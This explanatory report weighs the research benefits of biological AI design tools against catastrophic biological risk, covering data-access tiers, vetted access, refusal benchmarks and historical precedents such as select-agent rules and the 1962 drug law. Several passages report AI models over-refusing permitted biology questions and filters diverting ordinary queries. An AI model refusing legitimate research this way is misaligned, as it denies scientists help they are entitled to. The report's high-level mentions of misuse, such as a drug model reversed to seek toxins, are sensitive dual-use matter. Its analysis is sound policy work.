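# Weighing research benefits against catastrophic biological risk in decisions to restrict biological AI tools

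## What is gained and what is risked when a biological AI tool is restricted

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Researchers use them to look for medicines, vaccines and enzymes with much less laboratory trial and error. Some of these tools could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so governments, AI companies and scientists have proposed or adopted restrictions on them. Here, a restriction is any rule or practice that limits who can use a tool, its training data, or the materials needed to act on its output.

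Restricting a biological AI tool delays some research and prevents some entirely. The welfare lost as a result is the forgone benefit, and the part lost only through delay is the delay cost. The restriction is meant to lower a tail risk, which is a low-probability outcome at the extreme end of the range of harm, here an epidemic or attack with mass casualties. An analyst has to measure both the forgone benefit and the reduction in risk against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction.

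### What the tools do, and why they cause concern

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) reports that about a million computed protein structures are now available, in addition to the roughly 230,000 that laboratories deposited over 40 years. Other tools design new molecules. RFdiffusion proposes proteins that should bind to a chosen target. Evo 2 works on DNA roughly as a chatbot works on text. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of genetic code, and it can score a mutation or write a sequence as long as a small genome.

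Biological design tools have already sped up work on antibodies and antivenoms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several more cases, including a family of models whose designs for antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that kill microbes) showed activity in 97% of laboratory tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development.

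That last use is also a source of worry, because an attacker could use the same list of antibody-evading mutations that a vaccine maker needs to prepare for them. In chemistry, researchers reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours they had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Scientists have also used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

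Producing a working bacteriophage falls far short of producing a pathogen that could cause a human epidemic. Chan and colleagues found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed the design in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would need several traits at once, including efficient replication, transmissibility and the ability to evade the immune system, and someone would still have to make it. Existing studies of uplift (how much more a person can do with a tool than with the next best resource) find large gains on computer-based tasks and small or uncertain gains in laboratory work.

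There is also little evidence of actual misuse. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users may have been doing work that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research linked to hostile states, but said they did not show that an AI-assisted threat was imminent.

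### The kinds of restriction

The earliest way to restrict a tool is to limit its training data. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals and plants. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that withholding viral data makes a model perform worse on viral proteins and leaves its other abilities almost intact, but that further training on the missing data reverses the effect. This reversibility is one reason to control the data themselves. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with controls that tighten as the data become more useful for designing a dangerous virus.

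| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with usage logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viral families likely able to cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identity |
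| 3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants that exceed natural strains in those traits, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, inside a secure computing environment |

The proposal covers only newly created data, and it would lift the limits for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. It also gives researchers a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data. They call the levels preliminary because nobody has yet tested how much each type of data adds to a model's dangerous abilities.

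Developers can also restrict general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, by training them to refuse some biology questions or by putting filters around them. These models can explain laboratory methods, and they increasingly operate specialised design tools for users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark to help decide which questions models should refuse. It sorts 542 expert-written questions into 249 on catastrophic topics that a model should refuse to answer for general users, 149 on dual-use topics that it should answer for verified researchers, and 144 on ordinary or nearly sensitive biology that it should always answer.

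Developers have found that last group hard to protect. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the model launched, its filters passed almost every biology question to an older, weaker model. Constantin adds that beneficial work is hard to separate from dangerous work, since developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these diversions by about 85%, but over-refusal continues. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the benchmark, now reruns it regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the permitted questions to 57% in early November. Many of those questions were deliberately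 written to be close to the boundary of what is permitted, so the failure rate for everyday biology is probably lower.

A developer can also admit only vetted users. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a target. Anthropic similarly splits access to its most capable models, and did so again in its November 2026 release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give a rough idea of how much help an unvetted scientist loses because of the safeguards. On a test of general scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. These scores are averages over many tasks, so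 a virologist could still lose a lot of help despite the small gap.

Vetting suits a company better than a university. In a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera argues that the academic groups that build most design tools could not afford to run a vetting system. Outside developers would also no longer be able to modify a tool or build on it.

The DNA order is the last checkpoint, because a design cannot cause harm until someone makes it, and most people who want custom DNA buy it from a synthesis company. These companies can check both the customer and the sequence. Much of the checking looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss AI-designed proteins that keep a function while differing widely from anything in nature. Rivera therefore wants screening software that predicts what a sequence does, and treats screening as one safeguard among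 several.

### How much is restricted today

Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report also cites another analysis that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download and run them.

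The 3% figure does not separate harmless tools from dangerous ones, and a low share of tools with safeguards would be no cause for alarm if most tools had no plausible misuse. The 61.5% figure is based on few tools. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis examined 57 leading tools in detail; if both percentages refer to those 57, the high-misuse group had about 13 members, of which about eight were fully open. Accessibility also counted towards the misuse rating, so some of the openness in that group results from how the rating was defined. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which suggests that developers were not holding back the more dangerous tools.

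The EU AI Act mainly covers general-purpose models, not specialized biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate biological risks. That duty would not normally apply to a protein model from a university laboratory.

### An imperfect asymmetry

Most of the gains from an unrestricted tool are small, likely and spread over many people. For example, a laboratory saves a few weeks, or a drug candidate reaches trials some months earlier. A restriction delays much of this gain rather than eliminating it, because researchers can wait for approval or switch to another tool.

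The loss on the other side is improbable in any given year, but it could run to millions of deaths and is partly irreversible. The tool can't be recalled either. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and alter it in private, and Rivera sees no effective way to monitor or control it after that. A restriction is easier to undo, as Anthropic's August update shows, but lifting it would not bring back patients who died waiting for a treatment it had delayed.

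The contrast weakens further because some of the benefits also depend on rare events. A design tool may be most valuable when it speeds up a vaccine in the first weeks of a pandemic, and a restriction that slows this work raises the tail risk it is meant to lower. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's defensive uses as to its dangers. Bengio and colleagues likewise regard AI-assisted pathogen detection and vaccine development as a likely key defence, given how limited current safeguards are. Lifting data limits once an outbreak begins, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, would recover part of this benefit, but not the models and skills that researchers might have built before the outbreak. The burden of narrow biosecurity rules is also not small for everyone. It falls hardest on virologists, whose work matters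 most in a pandemic.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points to the risk of laboratory accidents, which happen often and usually do limited damage, whereas misuse is rarer and often worse. AI will probably let more people attempt more ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Training, containment and the reporting of near misses address this risk in a way that refusing to answer a suspected terrorist does not, and they hinder research less than closing a tool would.

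### Putting both sides in one unit

Analysts usually compare a likely small loss with an unlikely large one by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This requires a common unit, such as the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year that a patient rates at half of full health counts as 0.5. When the comparison has to be in money, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death, based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

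Take a restriction with invented numbers. It has a 90% chance of costing patients 2,000 QALYs a year through later treatments, so the expected loss is

0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 QALYs.

It also lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000. That prevents 100 expected deaths a year, worth $1 billion at the value above. If each victim would have lost 30 QALYs, the expected gain is

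(1 ÷ 100,000) × 10,000,000 × 30 = 3,000 QALYs,

and the restriction comes out ahead. If the reduction is only 1 in a million, the gain drops to 300 QALYs and the restriction does more harm than good. The two sides are equal at 6 in a million, which is the break-even value of the reduction in this example.

The arithmetic is easy, but forecasts of epidemic risk are far too rough to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from 1 in a million. Experience would not settle the question quickly either, because in almost every year the epidemic would not have happened even without the restriction, and the only observable effect would be the research it held back. People also disagree on a matter of principle that better data would not resolve. In terms of expected value, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10 million people is equal to the certain loss of 100, but some people think a catastrophe that could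 break health systems or governments should weigh more than the sum of its deaths.

### Who wants what

Many biologists and developers of design tools hold that the benefits of openness outweigh the present risks. They also care about safety, and by April 2025, 186 people had signed commitments on the responsible development of AI for protein design. At a workshop that January, several protein designers argued that a design is not hazardous until someone makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. On this view, controls should apply when someone orders DNA, and limits on models and data have definite drawbacks while preventing only minimal, poorly defined risks. Rivera largely agrees about today's tools, but adds that nobody can run a vetting scheme well until security experts specify which threats it should stop.

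A second group wants narrow controls on the most dangerous capabilities and open access to nearly everything else. Bloomfield and colleagues take this position, as do Marshall and colleagues, who argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge bears on catastrophe. More than 100 researchers also endorsed data controls at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed safety rules for early genetic engineering. If the dangerous part is that small and can be separated from the rest, restricting it could remove much of the risk while giving up little benefit.

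Others doubt that it is separable, or that developers can be left to set the limits themselves, and want broader restrictions. Some biosecurity experts would restrict access to the models as well as the data. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the US government to review powerful models, in place of voluntary consultations between companies and officials. They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey did not measure how large they thought the increase would be, and weighing risks against benefits requires that estimate. But the argument for broader restrictions does not depend on the survey, because hostile users can present dangerous requests as ordinary research. A filter strict enough to catch most of them will also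 stop honest scientists. Anthropic accepted this harm to legitimate research when it launched Fable 5, and within months judged it too great.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Rivera opposes vetted access for current tools but expects that new ones could merit stricter management in the near to medium term. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their tiers, which assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of how viruses behave before it can predict the most dangerous traits. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach comes to work well enough, restricting the small top tiers would protect much less, and the narrow restriction would have to be broadened or replaced by controls on DNA synthesis.

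## Estimating how much research a restriction stops, delays or moves

Estimating the forgone benefit starts with the exact wording of the rule. "Restricting protein design models" could mean a five-minute identity check or a ban on publishing model weights, and the two would sacrifice very different amounts of research benefit. The analyst needs to know what the rule covers (a model, a dataset, certain answers from a model, an order for DNA), who has to comply, which exemptions exist, how long approval takes and when the rule expires.

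The people a restriction covers are hard to count. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government tightened its rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regards as serious threats to public health or farming. Some laboratory safety experts expected the new rules to cover 200 to 250 laboratories. The committee that drafted the rules then counted 1,653 that held listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

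Even an accurate count can overstate a rule's effect, because some laboratories would have behaved the same way without it. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) collected accounts of the select agent rules from researchers, safety staff, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories. When the government required stronger physical security for the most dangerous agents in 2012, some research institutions had to invest heavily. Those with Defense Department funding spent little or nothing extra, because the department already demanded similar measures. Similarly, Evo 2's developers already choose to withhold some viral genomes, so a law requiring them to do so would have almost no effect on the model's present users.

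### Five things that can happen to a project

Once the rule and the counterfactual are written down, the analyst can sort the projects in scope by what happens to them. Some carry on unaffected. Some finish late because staff have to wait for approval. Some change, for example when a team switches to an unregulated virus or a weaker tool and learns something less useful. Some move to another laboratory, company or country, and some never happen.

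Suppose a strict rule covers 40 projects, each of which would have taken three years. The numbers here are invented.

| What happens | Projects | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 10 | None | 0 |
| Delayed | 12 | Six months' wait | 6 years of waiting |
| Altered | 8 | Loses a quarter of its value | 6 project-years lost |
| Moved abroad | 4 | Lost to the home country only | 12 project-years lost at home, 0 worldwide |
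| Abandoned | 6 | Loses all its value | 18 project-years lost |

The world loses 24 project-years of research and waits a total of six years for delayed results. The home country loses 36 project-years. A registration form that delays 1,000 projects by a week each would affect 25 times as many projects, but it would add only about 19 years of waiting and stop no research. Ranking the two rules by the number of users affected would wrongly make the form look more harmful to research.

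Small errors in the split change the estimate a lot. If two of the six abandoned projects had only waited six months, the total loss would have been 18 project-years instead of 24. The figure for abandoned work is also an upper limit, because scientists who drop a project usually start another. If the six teams' next projects are worth 80% as much, the net loss from abandonment is 3.6 project-years, not 18. Delays belong in their own column throughout because late results still arrive, and any lives or money lost during the wait are a separate calculation.

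A list of a tool's uses cannot replace this estimate. The list shows the value of having the tool, whereas the research loss from a rule is the difference between the research done with the rule and the research done without it. For example, antivenoms belong on any list of what protein design has achieved, but a rule that withholds data on the transmissibility of human viruses would not affect antivenom research. A list can also understate the loss, because it leaves out projects that people would have started if access had been easier.

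### What pathogen rules did to research

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied the scientific literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws tightened the rules. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Most measures of output, including the numbers of papers, authors and new authors, pointed to growth in the regulated fields after 2002. Research also did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions.

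Each paper took roughly two to five times as much US research funding after 2002 as before. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that a million dollars corresponded to an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. Researchers blamed the change on paperwork, guards, cameras and new walls, and some said their work took twice as long.

The rules probably explain only part of the drop in papers per dollar. Funding for the field rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and when a budget grows that quickly, much of the money goes into buildings, equipment and training that produce papers years later or not at all. Author turnover is better evidence of harm because it rose among select agent researchers but not among those who worked on *Klebsiella*.

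The effect on foreign collaboration is less clear than the news coverage suggested. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant that the laws had inhibited work between US and foreign authors, but in the published results, joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They declined only for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, the work that rules on possession should have affected least.

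Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, told Grant that clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer waited six to nine months to enter a lower-security laboratory for training. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a haemorrhagic fever virus that had killed a US soldier. She attributed the difficulty partly to foreign laws modelled on the American ones and to additional Army regulations, so the select agent rules did not cause all of the delay.

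Berger and colleagues also found in their interviews that some researchers redirected their work to unregulated subjects. Small and medium-sized drug companies hired contract laboratories for studies that used live select agents, and at least one large company closed some of its own laboratories and did the same. The contractors passed their security costs on to their clients, and through them to the government agencies that paid for most of the research. These costs left less money for research, but an analyst who counted only stopped projects would have missed them.

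Many public health and veterinary laboratories gave up their registration. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories are about 40 years old on average, so they needed expensive upgrades. They also tend to have open, shared rooms, which meant vetting nearly all the staff instead of a small team. Vetting could cost more than $2,000 a person for the most dangerous agents. When such a laboratory withdraws, few papers are lost, but one fewer place is equipped to work with a dangerous pathogen in an outbreak. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules could make society more vulnerable by holding back research on countermeasures.

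Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to quantify the losses, so their work is more useful as a checklist of burdens that analysts forget than as an estimate. A review board spends time on every proposal it reads, including the many that turn out to be exempt. Maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying it. A rule that requires laboratories to keep records of how they kill a pathogen may force them to repeat old experiments, even if the rule doesn't say so.

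The effects of direct halts to research should be easier to measure than those of paperwork, because funders know which grants they stopped. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the pause stopped 21 projects and the agency later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS exceptions included efforts to adapt the virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

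The ten exempted projects count as delayed, one of the five fates. The totals do not break down the other eleven into those that resumed, changed direction or ended, and they omit proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal. With so few projects, one important abandoned study could outweigh all the delays, so a count of grants is a poor measure of the size of the loss.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 had a wider reach. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. The NIH asked grant holders to search their own portfolios for affected work, and by that summer it had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Several scientists disputed that their experiments were unusually dangerous. If they were right, the disruption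 was due less to the ban itself than to an unclear definition, which stopped work the order was not meant to cover. The same could happen with an AI rule that refers to "dangerous capabilities" without listing them.

### Do temporary limits have temporary effects?

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could study newer lines only with non-federal money and had to keep that work separate from their federally funded research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because the work meant raising private funds and setting up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

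Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect on the whole field. They counted the papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating those written in the United States from those written elsewhere. The US share of world science was shrinking anyway, so they used RNA interference as a benchmark. This way of silencing genes also emerged from US laboratories in 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but faced no new restriction. If the US share fell in stem cell research but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

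US follow-on research fell short of this benchmark by about half in 2001, by 59% in 2002 and 2003, and by 29% on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The policy was still in force, so the recovery came from scientists working around it. Harvard, for instance, opened a privately funded stem cell institute in 2004, which had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006.

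When the yearly rate returns to normal, the earlier shortfalls remain. They add up to 0.5 + (2 × 0.59) + (4 × 0.29), or almost three years of expected US output over seven years. Some of the missing work moved abroad. A project that moves from Boston to Singapore lowers the US count and raises the foreign one, so comparing the two overstates the worldwide loss. The estimate also can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty that began with the 2000 election, when scientists did not know what the new government would allow.

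The choice of benchmark can hide a restriction's harm to research. When Furman and colleagues compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a significant US decline only in 2002 and 2003. But many laboratories could switch between these kinds of cells, so the policy probably affected the comparison group too. A study of limits on viral data would have the same problem if it used phage researchers as the benchmark and the limits had led some virologists to switch to phages.

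The sequencing of the human genome is a cleaner test of a short restriction. Between 2001 and 2003, the company Celera controlled access to genes that it had sequenced but the public Human Genome Project had not. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

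Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and about 3% had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. These differences overstate the effect of Celera's intellectual property, because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. After adjusting for this in several ways, Williams estimated that later research and products fell by about 20% to 30%.

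Williams's best comparison uses only Celera genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes would be released later. Papers on each set increased in the year of its release, and the yearly numbers then converged. But genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease through the end of the data. Williams could not rule out, in any year, that knowledge of these genes was simply one year behind.

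Failing to rule out a one-year lag doesn't prove that there was one, and the difference between the two sets was statistically significant in only some years. If the lag is real, a year of restricted access delayed each later discovery by about a year. The loss persists without growing, and the discoveries are still made eventually. For a restriction on an AI tool, most of the forgone benefit would then come from delay.

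Williams did not assess whether Celera's involvement was good or bad overall. Competition from the company may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, bringing many discoveries forward. Legal controls also do not always slow research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment. The practical terms of access may therefore matter more than the existence of a legal right. Celera's customers had to sign a contract before using the data commercially, whereas a researcher may be able to ignore a patent that nobody enforces.

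### Who loses most

Easing a restriction can reveal as much about its effects on research as imposing one. DuPont held patents on two ways of engineering mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco, and charged researchers for licences that also required annual reports. In 1998 and 1999 the company agreed with the NIH to replace these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. Mice made by a third method, knock-out, became no easier to get, so they could serve as the comparison group.

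Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, followed the papers that cited each mouse and found a significant rise in research on the newly accessible ones. Williams puts the increase at 20% to 40%, based on an early version of the study. The new work was also more varied. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), the team linked 2,171 mice to their original papers and tracked keywords that had never before appeared in research on a given mouse. Such keywords normally become rarer as a mouse gets older, but they became more common for Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements.

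Most of the additional citations came from newcomers at institutions that had not used the mice before. Surveying a tool's users can therefore underestimate how much research a restriction prevents. A laboratory that already has a licence can carry on as before, while one that wants to try a speculative idea sees the fee and does something else. The survey leaves out the second laboratory because it never became a user.

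Wealth also protected researchers from the stem cell policy. At the 25 leading US research universities, output fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. At other US institutions it fell by 46% and only partly recovered. Papers written with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that, whereas papers by purely American teams did much worse. A well-connected scientist could work with a partner who had legal access to the cells, but that option is of little use to someone without foreign contacts or private donors.

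There is less direct evidence about poorer countries. Berger and colleagues found that background checks took much longer for foreign nationals, largely because the necessary records were missing or hard to get, and that some laboratories stopped hiring them for select agent work. Many also cut back programmes for visiting scientists, which are one way to learn to work with dangerous pathogens. Vetting for an AI tool could run into the same difficulty if it relied on institutional records that a small hospital laboratory in Malawi, unlike a university in Boston, cannot produce. Some of the excluded scientists would work where outbreaks are likely to start, so the number of lost users would understate the harm.

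### From laboratories to software

The two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent papers should not carry over to software. Much of the increase comes from guards, walls, medical checks and the handling of physical samples, and restricting a model requires none of these. A vetted user might need an identity check and a secure computing environment, which cost money but don't require rebuilding the laboratory.

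The gene and mouse studies are closer precedents, because both involved terms on the use of information or a research tool. They also show that even fairly light terms can deter people, since follow-on research fell although Celera let academics use its data for free. But a biological design tool is usually only one way to reach a result. A team that loses access may be able to use an older model or go back to screening proteins in the laboratory, though this would take more time and money. Losses should therefore be smaller than in the stem cell case, where the policy withheld federal money from any work with newer cell lines.

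However, delays could do more harm with AI tools because the tools change quickly. Human genes were as useful in 2003 as they had been in 2001, but AI developers now replace their leading models within months. If approval takes six months, a researcher could get access only after the model has been replaced. On the other hand, a developer can correct a poorly designed software restriction for every user at once, as Anthropic did in August 2026, while a veterinary laboratory that has given up its registration may never register again.

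For a rule on access to data or a tool, a reasonable starting range is a loss of between zero and 30% of the research that depends on it. The lower end comes from the gene patent results and the upper end from the highest of Williams's estimates for the Celera genes. The mouse study supports a similar upper figure, because a 40% rise after access opened means that about 29% of the potential research had been missing before. The range applies only to projects within the rule's scope. If a model supports 1,000 projects and 50 of them need the restricted data, the loss would be equivalent to 0 to 15 projects. Applying the range to all 1,000 could overstate the loss twentyfold. The range is wide enough that the decision on a restriction could depend on which end is used. It also assumes that citations to a mouse or a gene are a fair measure of useful research, which is doubtful because a single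 vaccine can matter more than a thousand papers.

### Biologists refused by AI models

General-purpose AI models also restrict researchers when they refuse harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues review several attempts to measure this. One benchmark, OR-Bench, tested 32 models and found that those which blocked more toxic requests also tended to refuse more innocent ones. However, another project, FalseReject, found that training models to reason in a structured way about a request reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe, so at least part of the burden on researchers comes from poor design.

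Both benchmarks cover many kinds of harm, and biology may be harder because a routine virology question can closely resemble a dangerous one. BioSecBench-Refusal is closer to real scientific work. It gives AI agents 61 routine tasks drawn from the biological literature and 46 that conceal a hazard, and tests whether the agents notice the hazards without refusing the ordinary research. SecureBio recorded a jump in permitted answers for one Anthropic model, which shows how much the problem can change within a year.

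This is weak evidence for estimating how much research a restriction would affect. Experts wrote the BioTIER questions to resemble real queries, but a model should refuse most of them for general users, and many of the permitted ones touch on risky topics, so the mix differs from what a biologist ordinarily asks. A refusal rate also doesn't measure what happens after the refusal. One scientist might rephrase the question and lose a minute, another might switch to a different model, and a third might give up on an analysis that nobody else in the laboratory knows how to do. A benchmark records the same refusal in all three cases, but the first scientist's project is unaffected and the third's may be abandoned.

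Developers could learn much more from their own access schemes. If some laboratories approved for Mythos wait longer than others for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a backlog, Anthropic could compare their progress during the wait with that of laboratories that already have access. Williams used a similar difference in timing when she compared genes released in 2002 with genes released in 2003. Comparing laboratories this way would miss scientists who never apply, and the mouse study suggests that they may account for much of the lost research.

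## What a delay in biomedical progress costs in lives and money

If a restriction mainly delays discoveries, as the evidence on the Celera genes suggests, the analyst has to put a value on the delay. Economists have debated how to do this since the 1970s, mostly for medicines, because a drug regulator holds back a nearly finished product while patients go without it.

### The argument over slow drug approval

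Before 1962, a US company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and approval was automatic unless the agency objected in time. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof that the drug worked and ended automatic approval. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 per year from 1963 to 1970.

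In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether patients had gained or lost from the 1962 drug law. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared under the old rules, and sales data to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients. He also tested whether the law had kept out useless drugs. If it had, sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962 once doctors had tried them, but he found little difference. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, he put the law's net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in avoidable illness and death.

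The number of new drugs could also have fallen because chemists had already made the easy discoveries. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, tested this explanation by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies used the same science under looser rules. Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States, and drugs sold in both countries tended to reach British patients first. Critics of the FDA still rely on these two comparisons. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds a third comparison, with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed.

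Defenders of slow approval reply that a regulator can make two mistakes, rejecting a good drug or accepting a bad one, and that these comparisons mostly count the first. Their usual example is thalidomide, which injured more than 10,000 children. Most of them were outside the United States because an FDA reviewer held up the American application. She did so under the older safety law, so the case supports careful review in general but is little evidence for or against the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works. Better evidence for that requirement is that the FDA later checked about 3,400 products it had approved on safety alone and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman's result could still be right if doctors had largely stopped prescribing those products, but patients had paid for them and some had gone without a better treatment.

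One of Wardell's examples shows how hard it is to count the lives lost to delay. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could cause severe eye damage and scarring in the abdomen, and by 1976 its maker had withdrawn it from general use. Wardell was right about the wider class of drugs, since other beta-blockers do save lives after heart attacks. But an estimate of the American lives lost by waiting for practolol would have left out the harm that the wait prevented.

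Only the part of this debate about the harms of delay applies to restrictions on AI tools. A drug regulator delays a medicine to learn whether it is safe, so the delay itself benefits health. Restricting a biological design tool delays good and bad medicines alike, and the benefit has to come from lower catastrophic risk.

### What faster approval gained

In 1992 Congress passed the first Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid a fee for each application and the FDA in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used US drug sales and review times to estimate that getting drugs sooner was worth $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion to producers. They converted the combined gain to the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

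They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the acts and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone. But the figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale with undiscovered side effects.

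The life-years gained are converted from a dollar value, not counted from patients who lived longer. Both ends of the range imply a rate of $100,000 per life-year, and the total includes producers' gains. Counting only the benefit to consumers at the same rate gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, and the low end of that range is not far above the upper bound on harm. In a related summary, Philipson and Sun estimate the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The estimated benefits of faster review therefore still exceed the harms, but the margin could be small.

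### Valuing a longer life

Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, developed a method for valuing medical progress across a whole population. From the value of a statistical life they work out the value of a single year, which covers both what people consume in the year and the enjoyment they get beyond what they spend. The value of someone's remaining life is then a sum over future years:

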